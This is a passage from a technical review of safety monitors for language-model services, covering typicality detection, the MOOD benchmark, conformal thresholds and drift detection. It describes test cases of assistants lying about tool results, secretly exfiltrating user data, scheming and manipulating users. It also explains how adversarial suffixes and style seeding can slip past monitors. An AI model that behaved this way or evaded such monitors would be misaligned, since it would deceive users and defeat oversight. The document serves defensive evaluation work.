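The scores also depend on batch size. For safe prompts, the expected neighbourhood recall is k/n, where n is the number of queries in the batch. With k = 5, that is 0.025% for a batch of 20,000 and about 16% for a batch of 32. A density model fitted on large batches would therefore score ordinary queries in small batches as very unusual. The operator could fit the model on batches of the right size, or compare every query with the same stored set of safe queries. The second option would make the scores reproducible,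 but each attack would then be compared only with safe queries, never with other attacks, so the published accuracy would not apply.

Ganguly and colleagues ran T3 inside vLLM with batches of 32, checking replies every 20 tokens as the model wrote them. The checks slowed generation by 1.5% for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. The experiment didn't measure how many harmful texts T3 caught.

### Choosing the encoders and the safe set

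T3 is sensitive to its encoders. When Ganguly and colleagues tried embedding models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the SVM version missed 41% and 40% of the OffensEval tweets, compared with 2.0% in the main test. They conclude that T3's lead comes from the method and not the encoder, because the other distance methods remained poor. But T3's own miss rate on this set rose about twentyfold. It isn't clear whether the larger model replaced all three encoders. If it did, some of the loss could come from having fewer views of each text. An operator should repeat the evaluation after any change of encoder, even one that looks like an upgrade.

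The safe set matters even more, because it defines what counts as normal. Any harmful prompts in it make similar requests look acceptable, and if it leaves out a group of users, their harmless queries look suspicious. Its size matters less, since T3's AUROC levelled off at around 0.90 with about 1,000 safe prompts. A small, carefully checked set that covers an operator's users may therefore be better than 40,000 prompts from public collections.

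The reference data also affect comparisons with other methods. Relative Mahalanobis distance needs classes, which a set of safe prompts doesn't have. The evaluation used a random subset of the prompts as the class and all of them as the background. The subset and the full set have nearly the same average and covariance, so subtracting one distance from the other leaves mostly noise. The method's poor results in this evaluation are therefore weak evidence of how well it could work with real classes, such as the subjects of a company's support requests.

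### The wrong question, twice

Li and colleagues argue that a large distance in a model's features is not the same as coming from a different population. Their example of the dogs that a classifier couldn't tell from cats applies less to T3, because its encoders learned to represent meaning in general, not to separate a few classes. They also argue that even if the features contain the relevant information, the directions that matter depend on the unfamiliar inputs. This does apply to T3, because the operator doesn't have those inputs.

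In tests on four image classifiers, keeping only the directions most useful for detecting a particular set of unfamiliar images raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others. In text embeddings, subject and style probably account for much more of the variation than intent does, so a distance that uses all directions will mostly reflect subject and style.

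Li and colleagues conclude that no simple fix exists. Distance methods can still be useful, because the corrections by Ren and colleagues and by Müller and Hein made distances considerably more accurate. Uppaal and colleagues' near-perfect results suggest that distance measures unfamiliarity well when the new text comes from a clearly different source. It works less well for new subjects in a familiar style.

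Using distance to detect harm also assumes that unfamiliar prompts are harmful and familiar ones are safe, which T3's theory doesn't establish. Trust The Typical proves that, under certain conditions and with enough data, the average features of safe and harmful prompts differ. But the averages can differ even when most harmful prompts look like safe ones. Suppose 10% of harmful prompts lie in regions where safe prompts never occur. The average precision is then 0.9 for harmful prompts and 1 for safe ones. That difference is easy to detect in a large sample, but the other 90% of harmful prompts still have a precision of 1, the same as safe prompts.

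T3's results are therefore easier to defend as a measure of unfamiliarity than of harm, which a separate guard model can judge. This combination is tested in the next section. Ganguly and colleagues suggest pairing T3 with a method that reasons about intent in borderline cases. Borderline cases are hard to identify, though, because T3 may score a fluent harmful request as entirely typical, and the request would then never reach the second check.

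## Adding an unfamiliarity detector to a safety classifier: the MOOD benchmark

A service can also run a guard model to catch known kinds of harm and, alongside it, an unfamiliarity detector to catch anything new. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, using conversations in which an AI assistant deceives users, manipulates them or gives dangerous help. Their benchmark is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

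### Seven kinds of failure kept out of training

Outsiders rarely know what was in a published guard's training data, so it is hard for them to test the guard on unfamiliar failures. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guards on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts came from hh-rlhf, which also supplied part of T3's safe set. The team used a language model to generate replies with a chosen degree of harmful intent, and another model to rate how harmful the replies were.

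The training set leaves out seven kinds of failure, which serve as the tests. Four of them have unusual prompts:

- Jailbreaks (583 conversations), such as a harmful question in a simple cipher.
- False claims about tools (1,458). In one example, a request to create a playlist returns an error, and the assistant tells the user that the playlist is ready.
- Hidden tool use (1,488). In one example, a user asks whether 17 is a prime number, and the assistant secretly emails the user's data to someone.
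- Insecure code (1,998), where the assistant writes a program with a security hole.

The other three pair ordinary prompts with unusual replies:

- Scheming (1,006), where the assistant's visible reasoning reveals a harmful goal and a plan to hide it.
- Extreme sycophancy (2,203), such as lavish praise for a user who claims to have murdered 13 people.
- Controlling (1,499), where the assistant subtly pushes users towards actions that harm them.

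Feng and colleagues set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 2,160 familiar, safe conversations, then measured recall on each set of failures. Only about 22 of the safe conversations score above each threshold, so the actual false positive rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 1.4%.

Feng and colleagues also had a language model search samples of the training data for the excluded failures. In the guard's training set, it marked at most 3% of examples as matches for each of six failures, but 7.8% for controlling replies. They attribute most matches to mistakes by the searching model. The guard also caught controlling replies far more often than any other failure, so these replies may be less unfamiliar to it than the other failures.

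### Four ways to detect an unfamiliar conversation

**Ensemble disagreement.** Feng and colleagues trained five guards and used the highest of the five scores. Ideally, the guards' scores differ on unfamiliar conversations, so that at least one is high. But the highest score doesn't measure disagreement directly, since it is 0.9 whether all five guards give 0.9 or one gives 0.9 and the others give 0.1. A harmful conversation still passes if all five guards give it a low score.

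**Perplexity.** This measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text with tokens x_1 to x_T,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln q(x_t | x_1, ..., x_(t−1)))

where q is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to predict safe training conversations, so conversations unlike them should have a higher perplexity. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) applies the same idea to computer logs, using a model trained on normal entries to find traces of an attack.

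Feng and colleagues use the **Mahalanobis distance**, whose formula is in the previous section, to measure how far the guard's activations are from those for safe training conversations. They take the activations from the last layer at the last token. This adds little computation because the guard produces the activations anyway.

**Instruction tuning.** Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to follow general instructions, without specialized safety data. They then gave it a set of rules and asked it to score how well a conversation follows them, from 0 to 100. In a separate prompt, they asked the model how certain it was about its judgement, and they treated low certainty as a sign of unfamiliarity.

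### One sum and one threshold

The paper's introduction proposes flagging a conversation if either the guard or the detector objects to it. The experiments do something different. They add the two scores,

combined score = guard score + λ × unfamiliarity score

and compare the total with a single threshold. The weight λ is needed because Mahalanobis distances typically range from 50 to 100, while the guard's logits are much smaller. To use perplexity and Mahalanobis distance together, Feng and colleagues first normalize the two scores and average them.

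The difference matters most when the guard is confidently wrong. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 4. A conversation with a guard logit of −3 and a distance of 80 scores 5, so the monitor flags it. One with a guard logit of −6 and a distance of 90 scores 3 and passes, although it is more unusual. An either-or rule with a distance threshold of 85 would flag the second conversation.

Feng and colleagues choose the largest λ that doesn't lower recall on 784 familiar unsafe conversations at a 1% false positive rate. This requires no examples of the seven new failures, which keeps the test fair. But missing one more conversation lowers recall by 0.13 percentage points, which can be enough to rule out a larger λ.

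### Better on jailbreaks, nearly blind to deception about tools

The table gives recall for monitors based on Gemma 2, an open model from Google, in its version with 9 billion parameters.

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
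| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven new kinds | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

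The paper's main result is that average recall rises from 39% to 45%. These averages are meant to describe unforeseen failures, but they also include the familiar unsafe conversations. On the seven new kinds of failure alone, recall rises slightly more, from 31% to 39%, so even the best monitor misses 61% of them.

The ensemble caught 29.5% of the new kinds of unsafe conversations, slightly fewer than a single guard, because its five members gave very similar scores. The instruction-tuned model's rule score caught 13.6%. With five of the six base models in the study, that score caught nothing, even among familiar unsafe conversations. This is probably because the scores cluster, as described in the first section, which can leave no usable threshold at a 1% false positive rate.

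Perplexity helps little when only a few tokens are unusual. Suppose a conversation has 400 tokens with an average loss (−ln q) of 2, which is a perplexity of 7.4. If ten of them had a loss of 8 instead, the perplexity would rise only to 8.6. Feng and colleagues saw this pattern in conversations about tools, while flattery made many tokens surprising at once. A possible remedy, described in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), is to average the loss within short windows. A window containing just those ten tokens would have a perplexity of almost 3,000. In Google's tests, perplexity was very effective against attacks made of meaningless tokens but not against readable ones, and the paper warns that harmless code, mathematics and web addresses may cause false alarms.

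In their analysis of Mahalanobis distance, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a guard based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, running from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies were near this line, and conversations about tools or code were far from it. Feng and colleagues report that the distance helped most on the sets far from the line, but they measure improvement relative to the starting recall, which was close to zero on those sets. In percentage points, the distance helped more on the sets near the line. Recall rose from 55.7% to 62.2% on sycophancy and from 0% to 3.2% on insecure code.

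Some of the larger gains may come from the detectors picking up on unusual formats. The scheming replies contain a visible scratchpad, which ordinary replies in the training data lack, and many jailbreaks use ciphers or role-play. MOOD has no harmless conversations with scratchpads or ciphers, so it can't show whether the detectors would flag those too.

The result for Mahalanobis distance also depends on how Feng and colleagues computed it. They tried six versions, each pairing either the original model or the guard with one of three ways of summarizing the tokens. The version in the table raised the average over all eight sets by 6.0 points, while the other five raised it by only 0.5 to 1.8. That version also had the highest recall on familiar unsafe conversations, but only by 0.2 points, so an operator without examples of the new failures could easily have picked another one.

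### Detectors, larger guards and more varied data

Feng and colleagues conclude that adding detectors can help more than using a guard 20 times as large. In their tests of Qwen2.5 models, the guard with 1.5 billion parameters had an average recall of 29.3% alone and 36.7% with both detectors, compared with 36.0% for the 32-billion-parameter guard alone. The result did not hold for Gemma, where the 2-billion-parameter guard with both detectors reached 34.8% and the 27-billion-parameter guard alone reached 40.4%.

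The detectors also added very little to the largest Gemma guard, raising its average to 40.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect that poor training settings for that model were the cause. The rule for choosing λ may also be responsible, because recall barely changed on any test set, which would happen if λ was close to zero.

Allowing more false alarms raises recall about as much as adding both detectors does. At a false positive rate of 2%, the 9-billion guard alone caught 44.1% on average, almost as much as it did with both detectors at 1%. At a stricter rate of 0.5%, adding both detectors raised recall only from 33.7% to 35.5%.

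More varied training data helped more than the detectors did. Feng and colleagues trained guards on six of the seven new failures and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for each failure. The 9-billion-parameter guard's recall averaged 51.8%, compared with 39.2% when it used both detectors instead. Part of the improvement comes from similarity between the two sets about tools, but recall on scheming also rose to 81.6%, while recall on insecure code stayed at 1.9%.

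Feng and colleagues are more cautious about the benefit of varied data because of a second comparison. They trained separate guards, each on one extra kind of failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six relevant guards flagged it. On most test sets, this "union" did about as well as the single guard trained on all six kinds. But each separate guard wrongly flags 1% of safe conversations, so the union could wrongly flag up to 6%. The comparison therefore understates the benefit of training one guard on varied data.

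### The false alarms of an either-or rule

The same addition of false alarms affects any rule that flags a query when either the guard or the unfamiliarity detector fires. If they flag shares P1 and P2 of harmless queries independently, together they flag

P1 + P2 − P1 × P2

as Daugman, in *Combining Multiple Biometrics*, calculates for identity tests such as fingerprints and voices. Two detectors at 1% each therefore flag 1.99%. The total is 2% if they never flag the same harmless query, and 1% if they always do.

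To guarantee at most 1% in total, the operator has to divide that 1% between the guard and the detector, for example 0.5% each. Tightening the 9-billion-parameter guard from 1% to 0.5% lowers its average recall from 38.8% to 33.7%, so the detector must catch another 5.1 percentage points of failures to make up the loss. The guard ensemble is also an either-or rule, because the highest of its five scores exceeds a threshold exactly when at least one of them does. Its members were too similar to make up for the higher threshold.

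*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) proposes a slightly more generous rule. For each score, the operator computes the share of familiar queries that score at least as high as the new one. With two detectors and a 1% limit, the rule flags a query if either share is at most 0.5%, or if both are at most 1%. If the scores are independent, this flags exactly 1% of familiar queries. The full method adjusts the thresholds because scores from the same query are usually related.

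Magesh and colleagues also show that whether a sum or separate thresholds work better depends on how the scores change. Suppose that on familiar queries the two scores are independent and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the share of unfamiliar queries caught at a total false positive rate of 1%.

| Effect of the unfamiliar queries on the scores | Sum | Either-or |
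|---|---|---|
| Both rise by 3 | 97% | 89% |
| One rises by 3, the other stays the same | 42% | 67% |
| One rises by 3, the other falls by 3 | 1% | 66% |

Adding the guard's and detector's scores works best when a new attack looks both somewhat harmful and somewhat unusual, while separate thresholds work best when the guard is confident that an unusual attack is safe. Feng and colleagues tested only sums for combining guards with unfamiliarity detectors, so their results don't show which rule works better on the failures in MOOD.

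Adding a weak detector can also increase the total number of errors. In Daugman's example, a strong test has false-alarm and miss rates of 1 in 1,000, and a weak test has rates of 1 in 100. At these rates, a filter that receives 100,000 harmless and 100,000 harmful queries makes 200 errors with the strong detector alone. If it flags every query that either detector flags, it makes 1,100 errors, nearly all of them false alarms.

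That might still be a good trade if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The strong detector's 100 misses and 100 false alarms would then be as bad as 10,100 false alarms, while the either-or rule's errors would be as bad as about 1,200. But with 100,000 harmless queries and only 1,000 harmful ones, the strong detector's errors would be equivalent to about 200 false alarms and the either-or rule's to about 1,100. When harmful queries are rare, the second detector must have a very low false positive rate to be worth adding.

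### Harmless conversations in Swahili

These false positive rates apply only to familiar queries. To test unfamiliar but harmless queries, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. All thresholds still flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Monitor | Recall on the seven new kinds | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| With the instruction-tuned model's certainty | 34.0% | 1.1% |
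| With perplexity | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| With perplexity and Mahalanobis distance | 39.2% | 97.8% |

The monitor with Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly all the harmless Swahili conversations but only 2.7% of the conversations in which the assistant lied about a tool. The guard's last layer evidently represents a change of language much more strongly than this kind of deception. Perplexity provided more than half of the combined gain with far fewer false alarms on Swahili, so it may be the better choice for a service with users in many languages.

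*Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that developers should judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions, not whether it recognizes unfamiliar inputs. By that standard, all of these Swahili flags were mistakes, because the guard had classified every conversation correctly. But guards can misclassify harmless unfamiliar inputs. OutGuard, a guard for text and images described in *Safe responses matter* (2026), refused more harmless requests on unfamiliar data than on familiar data.

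These errors can be hard to see in the overall rate, as with the biology questions in the section on Anthropic's filter. If 1% of harmless traffic is in Swahili, the monitor with Mahalanobis distance flags only about 2% of harmless traffic in total, but almost no Swahili speaker can use the service normally.

### Folding harmless queries back into the training data

Feng and colleagues reply that developers can easily remove such false alarms by adding the harmless conversations to the training data. When they added 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's data, the share of Swahili conversations flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%.

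Twenty examples can have such a large effect because Mahalanobis distance depends on how much the training data vary in each direction. Suppose familiar conversations are about 60 from the average, and Swahili ones are 100 from it because a shift common to all Swahili text adds 6,400 to their squared distance. Among 40,000 safe training conversations, 20 Swahili ones make up only 0.05% of the data, but they add variance in a direction that had almost none. This divides the 6,400 by about 1 + 0.0005 × 6,400, or 4.2, which reduces the Swahili conversations' distance to about 72.

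The same change also makes harmful Swahili conversations look more familiar. Average recall would not reveal this, because MOOD has no set of harmful Swahili conversations. An attacker could send harmless queries in an unusual style, wait for the operator to add them, and then use that style for an attack.

The repair also comes late, because someone who reads Swahili must first confirm that the flagged conversations are harmless. Until then, the monitor keeps flagging nearly all Swahili conversations. Even after the repair, the false alarm rate for Swahili speakers is 7.6 times the 1% target. The operator has to repeat the work for each new language, dialect or document format, and small groups of users may never produce enough flags for anyone to notice the problem.

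Correcting errors for one group can also increase them for another. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) studied detectors of AI-written text, which often flag formal human writing. Calibrating on one wrongly flagged group lowered its false positive rate from 68% to 42%, but another group's rate could rise as high as 80%. Those detectors work differently from a distance measure, so the result may not apply to one. It still gives good reason to check several groups after each update, which Feng and colleagues did not do. Their reply is convincing for a large, known group of users with a few verified examples, but much less convincing for the many small groups that an operator hasn't anticipated.

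### Distance as one more signal

An operator could instead add the distance to the logistic regression described earlier, alongside the lexical, embedding and contextual scores. Fitting the regression to labelled queries would then set the distance's weight. Fitted combinations can work well if suitable data exist. NIST, the US standards institute, compared eight ways of combining scores from face and fingerprint systems, and logistic regression was one of the two most effective.

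The data requirements of the methods differ:

| Method | Queries needed for fitting |
|---|---|
| Either-or rule | Familiar harmless ones |
| Feng and colleagues' weighted sum | Familiar harmless and harmful ones |
| Logistic regression with distance as a signal | Familiar and unfamiliar ones, each both harmless and harmful |

If the regression is trained only on familiar queries, it can learn only whether small differences in their distances matter. If its unfamiliar examples are all jailbreaks, it will learn that unusual text is harmful and may flag harmless Swahili. If they are all harmless Swahili questions, it will learn that unusual text is harmless. The keyword flags in Akinrele and Gowda's test failed for a similar reason.

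The regression should also give the guard less weight on unfamiliar queries, which requires a term that multiplies the guard's logit by the distance. Suppose the distance runs from 0 for familiar queries to 1 for very unusual ones, the guard's weight is 1, and the product's weight is −0.5. A guard logit of −6 then contributes −6 to a familiar query's score but only −3 to a very unusual one's. The operator needs many kinds of unfamiliar queries to fit this term, because 1,000 Swahili questions provide little information about ciphers. Leaving out one kind at a time, as MOOD does, tests whether the fitted weights work on a new kind. Magesh and colleagues point out that without prior information about unfamiliar inputs, no method can guarantee how many of them it will catch.

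NIST found another method nearly as effective as logistic regression, and a filter could use a version of it that needs only harmless queries. For each detector, the operator computes the share of harmless queries that score at least as high as the new query, then multiplies the shares. A query with shares of 2% and 3% would pass a rule that flags queries when either share is below 0.5%. The multiplication method would flag it, because the product is 0.06%, below the limit of about 0.13% that keeps the false positive rate at 1% for independent detectors.

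The either-or rule is the easiest to start with for an operator who has no labelled unfamiliar queries. It records which detector fired, so reviewers can label the queries flagged only as unfamiliar, and these labels can later help fit a regression. The operator should also label a random sample of the queries that passed, because labelling only flagged queries doesn't reveal what the distance threshold missed.

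## A threshold with an error guarantee, and noticing when it fails

An operator can label a random sample of the queries that passed a filter and count the failures. A statistical bound turns this count into an upper limit on the failure rate among all passed queries, so the operator can choose a threshold that keeps the limit acceptably low. *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) does this for a router that chooses between a cheap and an expensive language model. The guarantee depends on new queries resembling the labelled ones, so the operator also needs a way to notice when they no longer do.

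### Deciding whether the cheaper model will do

Uddin and Bauer count a failure only if the cheaper model answers a query wrongly and the expensive one would have answered it correctly. If both would be wrong, using the cheaper model loses no accuracy. In their paper, "safe" therefore means that the cheaper model does no worse on a query, not that the query is harmless. The operator of a filter could use the same procedure with a different failure label, such as one that marks every harmful query the filter lets through.

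The router turns each query into an embedding of 768 numbers. A logistic regression then estimates s(x), the probability that the cheaper model will be good enough for query x. A high score here means more trust, the reverse of a suspicion score. Queries with s(x) ≥ t go to the cheaper model. The router decides before running either model, whereas Kotte's cascade always has to run the small model first.

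To choose the threshold t, the operator needs a calibration set of labelled queries that the regression was not trained on:

1. For each candidate threshold t, count the calibration queries with scores of at least t, n(t), and the failures among them, k(t).
2. From these two numbers, compute an upper bound on the true failure rate.
3. Choose the lowest threshold whose bound is at most α, the failure rate the operator will tolerate.

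The lowest threshold sends the most queries to the cheaper model. If no threshold qualifies, every query goes to the expensive one.

### The Clopper-Pearson bound

The bound in step 2 dates from 1934. It is the failure rate u at which a result as good as the observed one would be unlikely:

P(at most k failures in n queries, if the true rate is u) = δ

Here δ is the accepted risk that the bound is too low, so 95% confidence means δ = 0.05. With no failures, the left side is (1 − u)^n, which gives

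u = 1 − δ^(1/n)

For 100 calibration queries without a failure and 95% confidence, u is 0.0295, or about 3%. If the true rate were 3%, a sample of 100 would contain no failures only about 5% of the time. For 300 queries without a failure, the bound is about 1%. Each failure raises it:

| Failures observed | Bound with 100 queries | Bound with 300 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% |
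| 3 | 7.6% | 2.6% |

Showing that a strict limit holds requires many labeled queries. To show with 95% confidence that at most one in 1,000 passed queries is harmful, an operator has to label 2,995 of them and find none harmful.

Uddin and Bauer state their guarantee as

Pr(V(t\*) > α) ≤ δ, where V(t) = Pr(failure | s(x) ≥ t)

V(t) is the true failure rate among queries sent to the cheaper model at threshold t, and t\* is the chosen threshold. If many operators each drew their own calibration set and followed the procedure, V(t\*) would exceed α for at most a share δ of them. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) contrasts this with a weaker guarantee, which limits only the average failure rate over calibration sets. With α = 30%, the weaker guarantee would allow half of the operators to have a failure rate of 25% and the other half 35%.

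Methods of this type, called conformal, use held-out labelled data to set a threshold without assuming a particular distribution. The logistic regression doesn't have to be calibrated either, because the bound depends only on the failures counted above each threshold.

Whether a useful threshold exists depends on the overall share π of queries for which the cheaper model will do. Uddin and Bauer show that the share of these queries above the threshold must be at least C times the share of the other queries above it, where

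C = (1 − π)(1 − α) / (πα)

If C is 1 or less, the cheaper model could handle every query. In a filter where 1% of queries are harmful and the operator tolerates up to 0.1% among those that pass, C is about 10. A filter that passes 99% of harmless queries can then pass at most 9.8% of harmful ones, so its recall must be at least about 90%.

### Results on two question sets

Uddin and Bauer tested the router with Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4, which cost 24.5 times as much per query. Both models are old, but the procedure doesn't depend on the choice of models. The queries came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Uddin and Bauer set δ to 0.10 and compared their method with ordinary tuning, which picks the lowest threshold that meets the target on a validation set, without a safety margin.

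| Question set and target | Method | Sent to cheaper model | Failures among these | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, at most 30% | Clopper-Pearson | 36.7% | 28.0% | 35% |
| GSM8K, at most 30% | Ordinary tuning | 59.6% | 31.7% | 58% |
| MMLU, at most 20% | Clopper-Pearson | 90.3% | 19.1% | 87% |
| MMLU, at most 20% | Ordinary tuning | 92.6% | 19.6% | 90% |

On GSM8K, with about 400 calibration queries above the threshold, the observed failure rate had to be about 27% or lower for the bound to be at most 30%. Because of this margin, the method sent far fewer queries to the cheaper model than ordinary tuning did.

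The GSM8K comparison, which Uddin and Bauer treat as their key finding, is weak evidence. The test set had about 1,100 queries, and about 410 of them went to the cheaper model under their method, compared with 670 under ordinary tuning. The margins of error are therefore about four percentage points, which is too wide to show whether either method's true failure rate was above or below 30%. The results also come from a single random split of the data.

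The targets were also close to the cheaper model's failure rates without any selection. On GSM8K, the model failed on 35.4% of all queries, and the regression reduced this only to 28.0%. The regression's AUROC on GSM8K was 0.578, not much better than guessing. On MMLU, the failure rate without selection was about 21.6%, so excluding a tenth of the queries was enough to meet the 20% target.

The guarantee also covers only the average error rate over all queries sent to the cheaper model. The error rate for a single subject can be much higher, as with the refusals of biology questions by Anthropic's filter.

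### The order of the search

Step 3 of the procedure is flawed because it tests many thresholds on the same calibration data. Suppose the true failure rate is just above α at ten thresholds. Each has up to a 10% chance of passing the test by luck, so if the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be as high as 65%. The tests share most of their queries, which reduces that chance, but it can still be well above the intended 10% limit.

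*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes two solutions. One is to divide δ by the number of thresholds tested. With 200 thresholds and δ = 0.10, each test must then meet a δ of 0.0005, which takes about 3.3 times as many queries when there are no failures. The other is fixed-sequence testing, which doesn't require dividing δ. It starts with the threshold most likely to be safe, continues to less strict ones, and stops the first time one fails.

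Uddin and Bauer's search goes the other way. It starts with the lowest threshold, continues past every failed test and accepts the first success. They introduced it in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* and justify it by citing fixed-sequence testing, but that method stops at the first failed test. They add that the failure rate almost always fell as the threshold rose, in 99.3% of steps on GSM8K. This doesn't solve the problem, because a search from the bottom still tests every threshold that is too low before it reaches one that is high enough. They mention a stricter version that searches downwards, which an operator who needs the guarantee should use.

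A downward search may stop immediately because very few cases remain at the strictest thresholds, so the bound is high for lack of data. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026), a study of which hospital alarms can safely be suppressed, describes this problem. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) addresses it by considering only thresholds with at least 20 cases above them. That minimum is too small for a strict limit, since 20 queries without a failure give a Clopper-Pearson bound of 11% at 90% confidence. For a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, the search should start at a threshold with at least 299 calibration queries above it, and preferably more, because a single failure among 299 would end the search. Choosing the starting point this way is valid because it uses only the scores, not the labels.

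### The condition behind the guarantee

The guarantee requires the calibration queries and the new ones to come from the same population. Formally, they must be exchangeable, which means that the combined set of queries is equally likely to occur in any order. A new jailbreak technique, a different group of users or a change in the share of harmful queries would violate this condition. The bound is computed once from old data, so it would not reflect these changes.

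Violations of this condition affect real systems. *RouteNLP* (2026) describes a cascade of language models with a conformal threshold and a 5% target error rate. When the subject matter changed, errors exceeded the target and the cascade needed recalibration. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports that few studies test routers under such a shift. Uddin and Bauer did not test for it, since their random split puts similar questions in the calibration and test sets.

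Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, compared the language model that was least harmful on training data with the one that was least harmful on test data. With random splits, the model chosen on training data had a rate of harmful output 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points higher. When the test requests came from categories of harm absent from the training data, the gap was 4.5 to 11.3 points. Choosing a model is simpler than setting a router's threshold, but an operator who tests only on a random split could similarly underestimate the failure rate on new kinds of requests.

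### Comparing recent scores with old ones

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, a preprint from June 2026 that has since been corrected, Leong (2026) tests a monitor that needs no labels. It compares the classifier's most recent scores with a stored set of reference scores, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic:

D = max over s of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|

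F(s) is the share of scores that are at most s. Suppose 90% of the reference scores are at most 0.1, but only 65% of the last 100 scores are. The gap at 0.1 is then 0.25, and D is the largest such gap at any score. The 100-score window slides forward one query at a time, and the monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold.

Standard tables for the KS test give the chance of a false alarm for one comparison, but the monitor makes a new comparison after every query. Leong therefore ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts with no change in them, recorded the highest D in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of these values.

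The main experiment used four safety classifiers: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, and two smaller models, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind. The five new kinds included paraphrased harmful prompts, jailbreaks from public collections, and prompts with machine-generated suffixes designed to fool a classifier. With two window sizes (100 and 200 scores) and 20 random repetitions of each combination, there were 800 runs.

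In 86.8% of the runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and no alarm on a matching stream without a change. In the remaining runs, it raised an alarm too early or on the unchanged stream, but it never missed a change completely. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 queries. The delay varied with the classifier and the change, from about 24 queries for DeBERTa on public jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard 3 on prompts in Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore. An operator therefore has to measure the delay for each classifier.

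False alarms would be a problem for a busy service. Depending on the classifier, the monitor gave a false alarm on 2.0% to 9.5% of unchanged streams of 500 prompts. At these rates, a service would have roughly 40 to 190 false alarms per million queries, which a busy service might handle in a day. It would need a higher alarm threshold, set using much longer streams, and would then probably detect real changes more slowly.

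The harmless prompts must also resemble the service's real traffic. When Leong tested the monitor on a mixture of ordinary questions, code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on this mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

### A changed score distribution is not lost accuracy

Leong cautions that the experiment tested whether a change in the score distribution was detected, not whether a loss of accuracy was. The streams switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so even a classifier that labelled every prompt correctly would have produced very different scores and set off an alarm. In real traffic, a rise in the share of harmful queries could also set off an alarm when the classifier needs only the base-rate correction described earlier, or no change at all.

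One of the five tests shows this. Its prompts hid a harmful passage inside a long harmless text, but the software passed only the first 1,000 characters to the classifiers, so they received nothing harmful in 200 of the 300 prompts. The monitor still raised alarms, usually within 25 to 50 queries, because the long texts scored differently from the reference prompts.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Leong took 22 prompts whose suffixes had fooled DeBERTa into scoring them as safe, and used them as the new part of a stream. Successful attacks get the same low scores as harmless prompts, so the score distribution barely changes. DeBERTa's own monitor detected them in 2 of 40 runs, and the monitor on Llama Guard 3, which the suffixes were not designed to fool, detected them in 14 of 40. These rates are rough because there were only 22 prompts, but any test that uses only the scores can't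 detect an attack that leaves them looking normal.

A test on embeddings might detect such attacks. Leong also tried one that compares recent embeddings with reference embeddings. It detected the change in all 120 runs, but those runs did not include the 22 successful attacks.

### Adapting after an alarm

Once the monitor raises an alarm, the operator would ideally label new queries and choose a new threshold. Weighted conformal adaptation is meant to adjust the old threshold immediately, without new labels.

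The starting point is ordinary conformal prediction, which gives each query a set of plausible labels. For each calibration example, the system computes 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. It then chooses q so that about 90% of these values are at most q. A new query's set contains every label whose probability is at least 1 − q. Suppose the classifier gives "harmful" 70% and "safe" 30%. If q is 0.4, the set contains only "harmful". If q is 0.75, it contains both labels, and the system abstains, for example by passing the query to a person. As long as new queries come from the same population as the calibration examples, the set contains the correct label about 90% of the time, a share called the coverage.

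After a shift, some calibration examples resemble the new queries more than others do, so they should count for more when computing q. The ideal weight is

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

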